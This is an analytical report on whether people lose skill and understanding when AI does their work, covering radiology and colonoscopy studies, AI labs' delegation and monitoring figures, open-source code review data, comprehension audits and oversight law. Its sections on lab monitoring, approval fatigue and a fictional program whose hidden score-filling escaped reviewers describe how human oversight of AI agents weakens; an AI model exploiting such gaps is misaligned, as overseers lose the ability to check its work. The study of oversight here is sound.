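Radiology has produced much less direct evidence. In *Shifts in Pulmonary Nodule Detection After Stopping AI Assistance*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) asked three senior radiologists to reread 980 chest scans that they had reported before they used AI on such scans. By the time of the rereading, the radiologists had been using AI for about 26 months to find nodules, small spots in the lung that are occasionally cancer.

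| Reading | Scans with at least one reported nodule |
|---|---|
| Original report, before AI | 37.8% |
| Unaided, just after 26 months with AI | 26.5% |
| Unaided, after three more months without AI | 43.2% |

The first drop is large, with nodules reported on 110 fewer scans. But nobody had established which scans really contained nodules, so a higher figure isn't necessarily better. The radiologists may have become less willing to report doubtful spots and then more willing again, which would be a change in threshold in signal detection theory. Most of the difference came from nodules of 5 mm or less, which are often doubtful.

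The first reading was part of ordinary patient care, while the second and third were done for research, using the images alone. By the third reading, the radiologists had already seen every scan twice. There was no comparison group that reread the same scans but had never used AI, so it is impossible to tell how much of the change was due to AI.

Other studies of radiologists mostly measure how they perform while AI is present. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten radiologists in training read 112 breast examinations without AI and reviewed them with it at least four weeks later. They changed their classification in 9.7% of readings. Of the breasts that experts judged to need further action, they identified 72.0% without AI and 82.3% with it. In *Upskilling or deskilling?* (Savardi, Signoroni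 and colleagues, 2025), eight trainees scored chest X-rays with no AI, with AI on request and with AI built into the display. Like the experiments on automation bias, these designs can't show how the same people would read without AI after a year of using it.

US radiologists used an earlier generation of software, computer-aided detection, to read 5% of digital screening mammograms in 2003 and 83% in 2012, according to *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings*. Lehman and colleagues (2015) compared mammograms read with and without the software and found that it did not improve accuracy. Radiologists who did both kinds of reading found a smaller share of cancers when they used it. But this study also did not test for skill loss, because the worse results came from readings with the software on.

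### Lost skill, skill never gained and reduced effort

People may score low without AI because they have lost the skill, because they never gained it, or because they still have it but don't try as hard now that they expect help.

| Cause | Comparison that would reveal it | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Lost skill | The same person's unaided results before AI, with evidence that they are still trying | Regular practice without AI |
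| Skill never gained | People who reached the same stage of training without AI | Teaching the task itself, with or without AI |
| Reduced effort | The same person when they know that nobody else will catch a mistake | Changing expectations or workload |

Lost skill and reduced effort both count as deskilling because they lower unaided performance over time. Never gaining the skill doesn't count, because unaided performance was never higher. An analyst who joins the bank after it starts using the agent might score 50% on unaided files every year for a decade. The bank would notice the problem only by comparing those scores with the scores of analysts who had learned to set limits themselves.

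If AI caused the fall in Poland, reduced effort seems a more likely explanation than lost skill. The endoscopists had decades of experience and had used AI for only a few months. They also stayed in practice, since they did nearly half of their colonoscopies in the second period without AI. In the 1971 experiment, by contrast, the pilots whose reasoning declined after four months had not flown at all in that time. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors may become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without AI.

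Some laboratory evidence suggests that expecting help changes how people search. In *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?*, Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues (2019) had people search images for targets, with computer prompts available after the first search in one condition. They concluded that knowing about the prompts may have influenced the first search. But by the end, people had found about as many of the targets the computer failed to mark as they did without its help. Budzyń and colleagues cite an eye-tracking experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when AI was on.

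These experiments don't quite match the situation in Poland, where the endoscopists could see that the AI was off and so had no reason to expect help with that patient. Reduced effort could explain the fall only if a habit they formed on days with AI carried over to days without it.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest a more benign possibility in a letter about the study, also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They argue that doctors may shift their attention to work that AI doesn't do, such as exposing more of the bowel wall or deciding which growths matter. In their view, this "skill reallocation" is unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the abilities that people need when AI is absent or wrong. They recommend tracking performance with and without AI separately and scheduling regular work with AI off.

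The same could happen in lending. If the agent checks incomes reliably, it may be sensible for the head of lending to spend less time on them and more on whether the policy treats customers fairly. But somebody in the department still has to be able to tell when an income is wrong.

### A trial that would settle the matter

In their reply to van de Sande and colleagues and other correspondents, the Polish researchers called their own work "hypothesis-generating" and asked for rigorous trials. Their paper suggests a randomised crossover trial, in which each endoscopist would work for a period with AI and a period without it, in random order. A crossover has one drawback for this purpose, which is that a lasting loss of skill would continue into the period without AI. Separate groups would avoid the problem:

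1. About 200 endoscopists who have never used AI, half of them trainees, work unaided for three months to provide a baseline.
2. The researchers randomly assign half of each kind to use AI with most of their patients for a year. The others go on without it.
3. Every three months, everyone works unaided with a randomly chosen set of patients. The researchers record how long each inspection takes, and pathologists examine the tissue without knowing which group the endoscopist belongs to.
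4. Before some of these unaided sessions, a random half of the endoscopists learn that a colleague will review their recordings.
5. At the end, the AI group works without AI for three months.

Random assignment would control for changes such as the closure of a screening programme, because they would affect both groups. If the AI group did worse except when a colleague was going to check its work, the main problem would be effort. If its experienced members did worse even then, they would probably have lost skill. If its trainees improved more slowly than those in the other group, they would be failing to gain skill. The last three months would show how quickly people recover.

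The trial has to be large because a loss worth worrying about could be small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between detection rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, each group needs about

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

unaided colonoscopies. For a fall from 28% to 22%, that is about 810. For a fall from 28% to 25%, it is about 3,390, or 34 endoscopists with 100 patients each.

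Even that is too few, because patients of the same endoscopist tend to have similar results. If endoscopists account for just 2% of the variation in results, the required number rises by a factor of 1 + 99 × 0.02 = 2.98, to about 100 endoscopists in each group. The Polish study of experienced endoscopists and the Norwegian trial had 32 between them. (Using each person's baseline in the analysis would reduce the number somewhat.)

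Leaving AI off for some patients in the trial seems defensible, though some doctors might object that this would deny them a helpful tool. The Polish researchers point out in their reply that although several randomised trials found that AI improves detection, many observational studies found no benefit.

### What a detection rate offers

Researchers can at least carry out such a trial in colonoscopy, because endoscopists find adenomas in roughly a quarter of patients, so a few hundred cases give a usable detection rate. A pathologist confirms each adenoma, so an endoscopist can't raise the rate by mislabelling harmless tissue. The rate also matters to patients. GI & Hepatology News' *Late post-colonoscopy cancers tied to detection rate* reports ten-year data linking high-quality colonoscopy with fewer later cancers.

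Orzeszko and colleagues cite an estimate that a single colonoscopy misses about 26% of adenomas. Nobody knows which ones an endoscopist missed, but the adenoma detection rate is still informative. As long as the patients stay similar, the share who have an adenoma stays about the same, so a falling rate means that the endoscopist is missing more.

A manager's judgement has no equivalent of an endoscopist's detection rate. No laboratory test can confirm that a $5,000 limit was right, and how often a manager overrides the agent depends on the agent as much as on the manager. One-off decisions, such as which customers the bank should lend to at all, don't produce a rate.

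The bank can still copy the method for one part of the work. On randomly chosen days, analysts could review a sample of files without the agent and look for a problem that documents can confirm, such as a fall in income that an employer's letter shows to be temporary. Their detection rate would be the share of files in which they found at least one such problem. The bank would have to compare periods with similar customers, because a recession would raise the rate even if the analysts' skill had not changed.

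A department that examines 120 cuts a day could set aside 12 for this purpose, or about 250 a month. If analysts normally find problems in 28% of files, comparing two periods of just over three months each would be enough to detect a fall to 22%. The head of lending is harder to test this way, because a manager who personally decides 30 referred cases a month would need more than two years to get through the same number of files, even if every case were unaided.

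## What work records show about human review

Work records are much easier to collect than test results, because computers already log what people open, change and approve. Companies that develop AI are a good source of these records, since they leave much of their own work to AI and publish some figures about it.

### How much AI developers delegate

By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that the company merged (added to its shared codebase), up from low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines regardless of quality. The figure is a better measure of how much new code somebody would have to read.

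In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes to reduce one kind of error, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. That person would have come to know the fixes well, but someone who supervised them for a few weeks probably wouldn't.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI does, how well people can oversee the agents, and where the computing power goes. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), gives the main results. In August 2026 Claude "led" about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, and at least collaborated on more than 90%. Claude did the rating, with one copy studying how staff carried out tasks drawn from the company's records and another deciding how automated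 each kind of task was.

An AI counts as leading a task if it completes most of it from a high-level request while a human supervises, corrects and approves. Bodkin and colleagues point out that this definition doesn't require the human to understand the work.

*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent running time for every day of human work. Before June, the agents' total had been lower than the humans'. The median researcher, in a count that includes managers and infrastructure staff, used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay.

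METR, a nonprofit that studies AI capabilities, spent 11 weeks examining whether AI had sped up Anthropic's research. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*), and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR interviewed about 15 employees and saw internal data. An outsider would need similar access to study how well managers understand their organisation's decisions, but METR was studying speed.

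### Published metrics that come close to understanding

Bodkin and colleagues conclude that none of the metrics Anthropic and OpenAI publish measures staff understanding. The closest metric is how often people intervene in an agent's work. At OpenAI, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a human four to eight hours. At Anthropic, the rate at which staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude has fallen steadily for a year.

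The number of times people intervene in an agent's work doesn't show whether they understand it. Suppose two researchers each intervene once. One reads the agent's code, notices that it tests a model on examples from the model's training data, and tells the agent to use new ones. The other sees a suspiciously high score and types "try again".

A low correction rate is just as ambiguous. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude's success rate at Anthropic reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A session counts as a success if another copy of Claude judges that the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. But people don't correct mistakes they fail to notice, so if the judge misses them too, a less attentive user would raise the success rate.

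Anthropic's monitoring figures show that little of the agents' activity reaches a human reviewer. According to IT之家, an automated system checked over a billion agent actions in August and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50, or one in 2,000, go to people. Those may well be the most important ones, but reviewers can't learn from them what the system failed to flag.

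Claude also reviews proposed changes to Anthropic's code before anyone merges them. Anthropic estimates that these reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website claude.ai. The reviews are useful, but engineers learn nothing about the code from them unless they read the findings.

OpenAI reports that researchers post fewer questions in one of its main technical help channels, and that one team has stopped holding help sessions. Agents probably answer many of those questions faster than colleagues did, but managers may lose a way of finding out what their staff don't understand.

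### Staff who lose track of their work

In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them (Anthropic, 2025). More than half said they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of their work. Some worried about losing the skills they needed to write and criticise code. Some spent longer on certain tasks when they used Claude, partly because they had to understand code they hadn't written. A security engineer described one of Claude's proposals as "really smart in the dangerous way", with a flaw that only an experienced person would recognise. At the time, Claude was taking about 20 actions between human inputs, twice as many as six months earlier.

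By May 2026 one employee had not written any code for about five months. Another described days when everything broke for no apparent reason: "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." Bodkin and colleagues quote similar remarks by OpenAI staff. Daniel Selsam, a researcher, wrote that he barely looked at raw code and that researchers were "losing the ability and the will to take true ownership" of work done by models. A pseudonymous colleague, roon, said that staff had no real choice but to ask one copy of the company's Astra model to read another's output.

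These remarks can't show how common the experience is, because Anthropic and Bodkin et al. chose which ones to publish. They are still credible evidence that it happens, because they are admissions of ignorance.

### How agents wear down attention

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that how companies design agents makes such lapses likely. The person using an agent wants to finish a task but also has to supervise the agent doing it. They must repeatedly give the agent permission to continue, and after enough harmless requests they stop reading them, a problem called approval fatigue. The agent also produces plans, reasoning and messages to other programs faster than anyone can review them.

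People cope by taking shortcuts. Experienced developers may treat an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do, or assume that code is correct because it passes automated tests. As the agent needs less help, they become more distant from the code and find even simple faults harder to fix. The paper also warns of a feedback loop, because developers often train AI systems on human feedback and careless approvals could teach an agent that poor work is acceptable.

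This position paper draws on other people's research, including developers' accounts of their own work, and doesn't measure how much attention any design requires. A bank could check part of the argument in its own logs. If approval fatigue affects the head of lending, the time spent on each file should fall as the number of requests in a session rises, even when the files are equally complicated.

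### Code review in 224 organisations

Open-source software projects publish unusually detailed records of human review. A developer submits a proposed change, called a pull request, and other people can comment on particular lines before somebody merges or rejects it. Bodkin and colleagues collected these records from GitHub, a site that hosts software projects, for all the public projects of 179 AI developers and the AI projects of 45 larger organisations.

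The researchers compared the first three months of 2024 with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026. Over that time, merged changes rose from about 54,000 to 162,000 a quarter. To treat old and new changes alike, they counted only what happened within eight weeks of each submission.

| Changes | Reviewed by a human, early 2024 | Reviewed by a human, June 2026 | Comments per 1,000 lines, early 2024 | Comments per 1,000 lines, June 2026 |
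|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detected AI use | 77% | 79% | 3.96 | 1.82 |
| Detected AI use | None detected | 71% | None detected | 1.44 |
| High-volume accounts | 49% | 20% | 1.8 | 0.80 |

Among changes without detected AI use, the share that someone other than the author formally reviewed stayed near 80% throughout, but comments per 1,000 lines fell to 46% of their early-2024 level. For AI-assisted changes, the comment rate was down to 36% of that same level. These comment rates cover only changes that a human reviewed, leave out general remarks, and count at most 20 comments per reviewer on each change.

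The 42 high-volume accounts are those that merged at least 300 changes in one of the quarters studied. Their share of all merged changes grew from 4.7% to 15.2%. Bodkin and colleagues call the accounts' owners "fleet operators" because they use automation tools, but did not check whether those tools involved AI. The fall in these accounts' review rate depends on which projects one includes. In the 332 projects that were active in every quarter, people reviewed 44% of these accounts' changes in June 2026, so newer or less active projects must account for much of the fall.

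AI use is hard to detect because some tools leave no trace. The researchers looked for labels that coding tools attach to their work, accounts that belong to agents, and telltale names for the branches where developers prepare changes. They found AI in 17% of submitted changes by the second quarter of 2026, which is therefore a minimum. Regular contributors with no detected AI use submitted 2.3 times as much code as in early 2024, so some of them were probably using it too. If so, the difference between the first two rows of the table is larger than it looks.

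The gap in review rates, typically about eight percentage points, also disappears when each project is weighted by its number of core contributors. With that weighting, Bodkin and colleagues found that people reviewed 78% of both kinds of change in June 2026. The table instead counts every change equally, so busy projects dominate it.

A bank would face the same choice. Suppose one loan officer approves 900 cuts to customers' credit limits and opens the customer's income records for 20% of them, while nine others approve 100 each and open the records for 80%. The average officer opens the records 74% of the time, but only half of the customers had their records opened. The first figure describes the staff, and the second matters more to the customers.

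Private companies may review code differently. The public can't read AI laboratories' internal code reviews on GitHub, and Bodkin and colleagues accept that their findings may not apply to these laboratories.

### What fewer comments may mean

The fall in comments per line looks like a loss of attention, but the monthly totals that Bodkin and colleagues publish suggest that much of it comes from larger changes:

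| Changes that a human reviewed | Lines per change | Comments per change | Comments per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024, no detected AI use | 366 | 1.45 | 3.96 |
| June 2026, no detected AI use | 603 | 1.10 | 1.82 |
| June 2026, detected AI use | 772 | 1.11 | 1.44 |

For changes without detected AI use, comments per change fell by about a quarter, while the average change grew by 65%. AI-assisted changes got as many comments each as the others. Across all three groups, people wrote about twice as many comments a month in June 2026 as in early 2024, but on nearly five times as much reviewed code. (The later figures also cover more projects.)

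Reviewers may therefore have been reading larger changes less closely. But the line counts include software-generated files, and if those account for much of the growth, reviewers had good reason to skip much of it.

Reviewers would also comment less if the code were better, just as people override a better agent less often. Faults discovered after release should then become rarer too. At Anthropic, many staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by May 2026. If the same was true in open-source projects, better code can't explain why comments halved.

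Another possibility is that AI reviewers now find the obvious faults first. If so, human comments should drop when a project starts using an AI reviewer, and drop less in similar projects that don't use one. People may also now ask an AI privately about code they don't understand instead of leaving a question for its author.

If reviewers understand less, they should do badly on questions about changes they have just approved. Counting their comments cannot replace that test. Bodkin and colleagues cite research from 2013 and 2014 in which reviewers said their main challenge was understanding the change, and greater participation in reviews predicted fewer faults after release. These findings make comments a reasonable place to look for problems, but the research predates coding agents.

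They also give a fictional example, drafted by Claude, of a team whose work looked healthy. Its code passed the automated tests, and colleagues reviewed every change in the normal time. The team could explain the design of its program, which ranked AI training runs and passed on the best result. But the team leader believed that the program left out runs that stopped early. It actually filled in their missing scores with the median of the other runs, so an unfinished run could rank first based on results it had never produced. One sign of a possible problem was that comments per line had fallen while the team's output tripled.

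### Five families of proxy metrics

A proxy metric is a quantity that is easy to record, such as review time, used as a stand-in for comprehension. Bodkin and colleagues propose five families for AI laboratories, and each has a rough equivalent at the bank:

| Family | What an AI laboratory would record | What the bank could record | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | How concretely people tell an agent what to do, and how they maintain those instructions | The head of lending's changes to the agent's policy | The agent drafted the changes |
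| Interaction | How far people question, probe and redirect the agent | Questions about a proposed cut | More questions may mean more confusion |
| Inspection | How often and how long people look at its output | Which records a lender opened, and for how long | A lender left the file open over lunch |
| Documentation | How complete and accurate the documents are, and how much people revise them | Lenders' notes on referred cases | The lender pasted in the agent's reason |
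| Review | How often and how quickly people review code, and how much they comment | Objections and comments in the approval queue | The agent made fewer mistakes |

Bodkin and colleagues have collected only the review metrics so far. Most of the others require transcripts of people's sessions with agents, and nobody has yet piloted them. The team doesn't set a level below which any of these metrics would prove that people have stopped understanding their work, and doesn't treat stable figures as proof that people still understand it. They want to use the metrics to decide where to look more closely, and to check them against comprehension audits, in which the people responsible for a piece of work must show an independent examiner that they understand it.

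### Records in lending, hiring and purchasing

Work records are better evidence that a manager didn't know something than that they did. Suppose a customer's parental leave is mentioned only in her employer's letter, and the log shows that the head of lending approved the cut to $3,000 without opening it. Unless someone mentioned the leave, the head of lending can't have known about it. If the log showed that they had opened the letter, they might have read it carefully or closed it after two seconds without taking anything in.

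The most useful records therefore concern information that the AI did not put in front of the reviewer:

| Work | AI's part | Records worth keeping |
|---|---|---|
| Lending | Proposes a new limit and gives a reason | Whether the lender opened the income records before approving, and what they wrote before seeing the agent's reason |
| Hiring | Ranks 300 applicants and recommends ten | Whether the recruiter read any of the other 290 applications, and whether their notes include facts missing from the AI's summary |
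| Purchasing | Compares quotes and recommends a supplier | Whether the buyer opened the losing quotes, questioned a supplier or changed the requirements |

A hiring manager who reads only the ten recommended applications can judge whether those people seem suitable, but can't tell whether the AI rejected someone better. Reading even ten of the others, chosen at random, would give the manager some idea of how the ranking works.

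Each organisation should also record how large each decision is. If the bank's agent starts grouping limit cuts into batches, and the head of lending still writes one comment per batch, comments per customer will fall even though comments per approval have not changed. Comments per order would fall in the same way if a purchasing system started combining several orders into one contract.

Staff who know the bank counts the documents they open may open some just to raise the count. The bank can reduce this temptation by using the logs to choose which decisions to ask lenders about, rather than to rate the lenders. It should also tell staff what it records and why, because detailed logs can feel like surveillance.

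To check whether opening the income records is a good sign that lenders understand a decision, the bank could test them on 200 decisions and compare their scores with the logs of which records they opened. But lenders may open the records mainly for difficult cases, so they could score lower on those cases even if the records helped. The bank could avoid this problem by requiring lenders to open the records for a random half of the cases and letting them choose for the rest.

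## Comprehension audits and signed statements of understanding

Work records can suggest that managers have stopped understanding decisions, but they can't confirm it, and no one is required to act when the figures look bad. Three proposals from 2026 would make testing people's understanding an ongoing duty. None has a track record yet with the people it is meant for.

### How a comprehension audit works

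Bodkin and colleagues designed comprehension audits for companies that build the most advanced AI models. They expect the volume of AI-written work to overwhelm its supervisors long before AI produces anything an expert couldn't follow. The audits use a sample of the work to check whether people have kept up.

The auditors examine a "contribution", meaning a unit of work that changes the company's products or beliefs, such as an experiment or a new way of training a model. It may contain hundreds of code changes. Whoever directed the work and accepted the result must answer for all of it, no matter how much of it AI did.

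The bank's closest equivalent is a change to its lending policy or to the agent, because one customer's limit hardly justifies a hearing. Suppose that in February the head of lending approved a new rule, under which the agent treats any fall in income of 30% or more as grounds for a cut. An audit of that rule would run as follows:

1. The auditors, who have already spent a couple of weeks learning how the lending department works, select the rule. They may have drawn it at random or noticed a warning sign, such as approvals getting faster.
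2. They study the rule, the tests behind it and the record of the decision without telling the head of lending.
3. They announce the audit, leaving too little time for anyone to learn the material from scratch. The department proposes who will attend, and the auditors check those names against the record of who did the work.
4. The people responsible answer questions for up to 90 minutes.
5. The auditors write a report with a grade, let those who attended ask for corrections, and send it to the department's managers and to whoever oversees them.

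If the department doesn't hold the meeting in time, the rule is suspended until it does. The auditors may decide while preparing that they don't need a meeting, as long as they explain why in writing and didn't pick the rule at random.

### The questions and the grade

The meeting resembles the oral defence of a thesis. People may use an AI assistant to find and display files, but not to analyse them or compose answers. They must also point out anything they learned only after the work was finished. The auditors may use AI more freely while preparing, but they must ask the questions and justify the grade from their own understanding.

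How much people need to know depends on the topic:

| Required depth | At an AI laboratory | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough understanding | Design, behaviour of the software, reasons for changes | How the policy and agent fit together, what the agent does with unusual files, why the bank adopted the rule |
| Good familiarity | Main findings and analysis of results | Test results, loss figures and any oddities in them |
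| No more than the industry knows | Root causes of a model's behaviour | Internal computation of the agent's language model |

For each question, only one person present needs to be able to answer. The auditors also follow up on answers instead of reading from a fixed list. In the fictional example of the program that ranked training runs, the auditor found the team leader's mistake only by asking to see where the code left out unfinished runs. Similarly, the head of lending might say that the agent ignores temporary falls in income, and the auditor would ask to see what it did with a customer on parental leave.

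Auditors give each team one of three grades. A team passes if someone could answer adequately on every aspect the auditors examined. It passes conditionally if the gaps are only in less important areas, with a deadline for closing them. It fails if there is even one critical gap in a central area.

After a failed audit, the company must pause the release of every system that depends on the contribution, including releases for internal use, until the auditors verify that people understand it. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw the affected releases. The team can appeal to a review board, which relies mainly on the record of the original meeting so that nobody gains extra time to study. The pause stays in force during the appeal.

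After a failed audit, a bank could go back to the last version of the policy that passed. It couldn't simply switch off its agent, because someone has to keep reviewing limits.

A team can pass the audit even if it made a poor decision. In a second fictional example, an engineer saw one test score swing by six points, ran the test again, and reported the second result. The engineer couldn't say which of three possible causes was responsible for the swing, or justify discarding the first run. The team still passes because the engineer knew what had happened and could reason about it. The auditors only recommend more careful analysis and record-keeping. Grading only understanding gives people less reason to hide mistakes, but it means the bank would need a separate check on whether the February rule is any good.

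A team that can't explain its own core design normally fails, but it gets a conditional pass if that is because key members have left. For important systems, Bodkin and colleagues suggest giving the successors about two months to learn the work. This leniency is odd, because having a good reason for not understanding its agent doesn't make the bank's customers any safer. It might be wiser to freeze changes to that part of the agent until somebody understands it.

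### What seventeen audits can show

Bodkin and colleagues calculate how many audits a company needs in order to discover a widespread loss of understanding. Suppose a share *p* of all contributions would fail, and the auditors choose *n* of them at random. Each one passes with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

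If a quarter of the work would fail, 17 audits give 1 − 0.75¹⁷ = 99.2%. Rearranging the formula gives the number of audits needed for any target:

*n* = ln(1 − target) ÷ ln(1 − *p*), rounded up

| Share of work that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of a failure | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

On these figures, the audits would probably catch a severe problem, but passing them all does not rule one out. If all 17 audits end in a pass, the failure rate could still be as high as about 16% at 95% confidence (the *p* for which (1 − *p*)¹⁷ = 0.05). A company with a perfect record for the quarter could therefore still have nearly one contribution in six that nobody adequately understands. It would need 59 passes in a row to bring that upper limit down to 5%, and 299 to bring it to 1%.

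The formula also assumes that the auditors notice every failure of understanding. If they notice only 60%, then 17 audits have a 94% chance of finding a failure when a quarter of the work is poorly understood, and even if all 17 pass, the true share of poorly understood work could be as high as about 27%.

Another assumption is that contributions fail independently. Seventeen rules written by the same three analysts provide less information than seventeen written by different teams. A bank that changes its lending policy only ten times in a quarter, however, could audit all ten changes instead of estimating from a sample.

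Auditors who follow warning signs will probably find more failures per audit than auditors who choose at random, but their failure rate won't represent the company's work as a whole. Bodkin and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the two kinds of audit separately.

### The Personal Understanding Statement

A comprehension audit examines a team's completed work. The Personal Understanding Statement, from Barrett and colleagues, is written by a single decision-maker before going ahead with a decision. It accompanies a longer document, the Understanding Basis (UB), in which technical experts explain why they consider the system safe, what evidence they have, and which simplifications they relied on. The decision-maker then has to defend this claim: "My understanding is sufficient to make decision D, on the basis of UB."

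For the February rule, the head of lending might write, "I understand this rule well enough to approve it for salaried customers, based on the risk team's report." This is easier to examine than "I understand the agent" because it names the decision and leaves out customers the head of lending is less sure about.

The statement also lists what the decision-maker doesn't understand. Barrett and colleagues call this list the residual-incomprehension register. They call a gap in understanding "felicitous ignorance" if the decision doesn't depend on it.

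This makes it easier to admit ignorance, but people can't list gaps they have never noticed, and they find it hard to judge whether a decision depends on something they don't understand. The head of lending may write that the approval doesn't depend on how the agent reads employers' letters, without knowing that those letters are where parental leave appears. Someone who tests the agent should therefore check such judgements too.

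Barrett and colleagues propose several exercises to stop decision-makers from passively accepting a well-written document. They call this "designed friction". At the bank, the head of lending would:

- retell part of the risk team's argument as a story in their own words,
- defend the rule without help from AI,
- respond to an AI-written argument that sounds plausible but contains a logical flaw,
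- go through the report item by item with a fixed list of prompts, as chemical engineers do when they look for hazards in a plant.

The head of lending would, for example, use the prompt "more" to ask what happens if far more customers than expected lose 30% of their income at once, as in a recession. They would use "late" to ask what the agent does when a pay slip arrives after the review.

The statement also records any unease about the report. Unease is a reason for the decision-maker to look harder, for instance for an awkward fact that the report leaves out, but it isn't evidence that something is wrong. If the unease remains after the search, it counts as an objection that someone has to answer. The possible results are that the person's understanding is sufficient, sufficient with reservations, or insufficient.

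Nobody has yet taken the tests from the robotics trial, so it is unknown how long an executive would need to complete them, whether two examiners would agree on the result, or whether people who pass make better decisions. Without the tests, the statement is only a long self-rating, and an executive who needs one before a launch can have a chatbot draft it.

### The Cognitive Integrity Threshold

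Both proposals need a standard for how much understanding is enough. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, offer the Cognitive Integrity Threshold, the minimum understanding that meaningful oversight requires in a given role. They divide it into three capacities, which the bank could check without AI help:

| Capacity | Meaning | Possible check for the head of lending |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Finding contradictions and unsupported steps in fluent output | Find the flaw in a persuasive reason for a cut |
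| Reconstruction | Rebuilding the reasoning under time pressure | Work out a suitable limit from the records in ten minutes |
| Boundary awareness | Recognising when to stop or call someone else in | Pick out the files with too little evidence for any decision |

A person can't make up for weakness in one capacity with strength in another. Suppose the bank requires at least 60% on each check, and the head of lending scores 90%, 80% and 40%. Their average is 70%, but they are below the threshold because they don't recognise when a case should go to somebody else. (The figures are only an illustration, since Lin and colleagues don't propose any.)

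The threshold requires less than full manual skill. A doctor must be able to list possible diagnoses, notice contradictions and recognise when to escalate, but doesn't have to be able to diagnose every patient without AI. A head of lending who has become slow at setting limits by hand might still meet the threshold.

Lin and colleagues also argue that oversight tends to collapse suddenly instead of declining steadily. They reason that a working AI hides the gaps in people's understanding until something unusual happens and people need that understanding all at once. The argument is plausible, but it rests on other people's research and doesn't establish a sharp threshold. The Boeing 747 pilots who flew without their usual automation had many kinds of partial failure instead of a single collapse.

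A bank with enough managers could test for a threshold by comparing their scores on comprehension probes with the share of planted errors they catch. If there is one, the catch rate should drop sharply below a certain score. If the rate falls gradually, the pass mark is a choice about how much risk the bank will accept, and the board should make that choice openly.

Lin and colleagues are more specific about what to do when people can't reach the threshold. The organisation should redesign the work so that people do more of the reasoning, narrow the person's role or add a second reviewer, or give the responsibility to someone who can meet the standard. It shouldn't leave a manager responsible for decisions that the job makes impossible to check.

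### Human oversight in European law

The EU's AI Act sets rules on understanding for "high-risk" systems. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes that these include systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness, so a European bank should expect the rules to cover its credit-limit agent.

The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14*, on human oversight, requires the provider of a high-risk system to supply it in a form that enables overseers to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations", interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, override it and stop it. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate". The article doesn't require anyone to test whether overseers understand the system.

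The bank also has duties. Bluenote Logic's *Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* quotes Article 26(2), which requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. But the European Commission's *Article 26* leaves them free to organise their own resources for carrying out the oversight measures that the provider specifies. The bank could use a comprehension test to show that its head of lending is competent, but a training certificate would be cheaper.

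These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them. *Artificial Intelligence*, an EEAS announcement on the EU diplomatic service's site, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. The amendments are already in force, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

How strict Article 14 is in practice will depend on how regulators check compliance. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) describes two approaches. In the first, an inspector uses a checklist to confirm that overseers have had training and that the system has a stop button. In the second, researchers record whether overseers detect bad outputs and override them correctly while monitoring the system for a set period. Only the second would reveal that a head of lending who attended the training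 still can't find a wrong limit.

### Bank supervision in the United States

On 17 April 2026, three US banking agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, which is the risk of loss from relying on a faulty or misused model. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, says the new guidance covers the development, validation, monitoring and governance of models. It excludes generative and agentic AI because these are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance would therefore cover the bank's old statistical scorecard but not the agent that replaced it.

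The guidance wouldn't require anyone to test managers even if it did cover agents. It contains no enforceable standards, and the agencies won't criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it. They planned to ask banks about their use of AI, including agents, as a possible step towards further measures.

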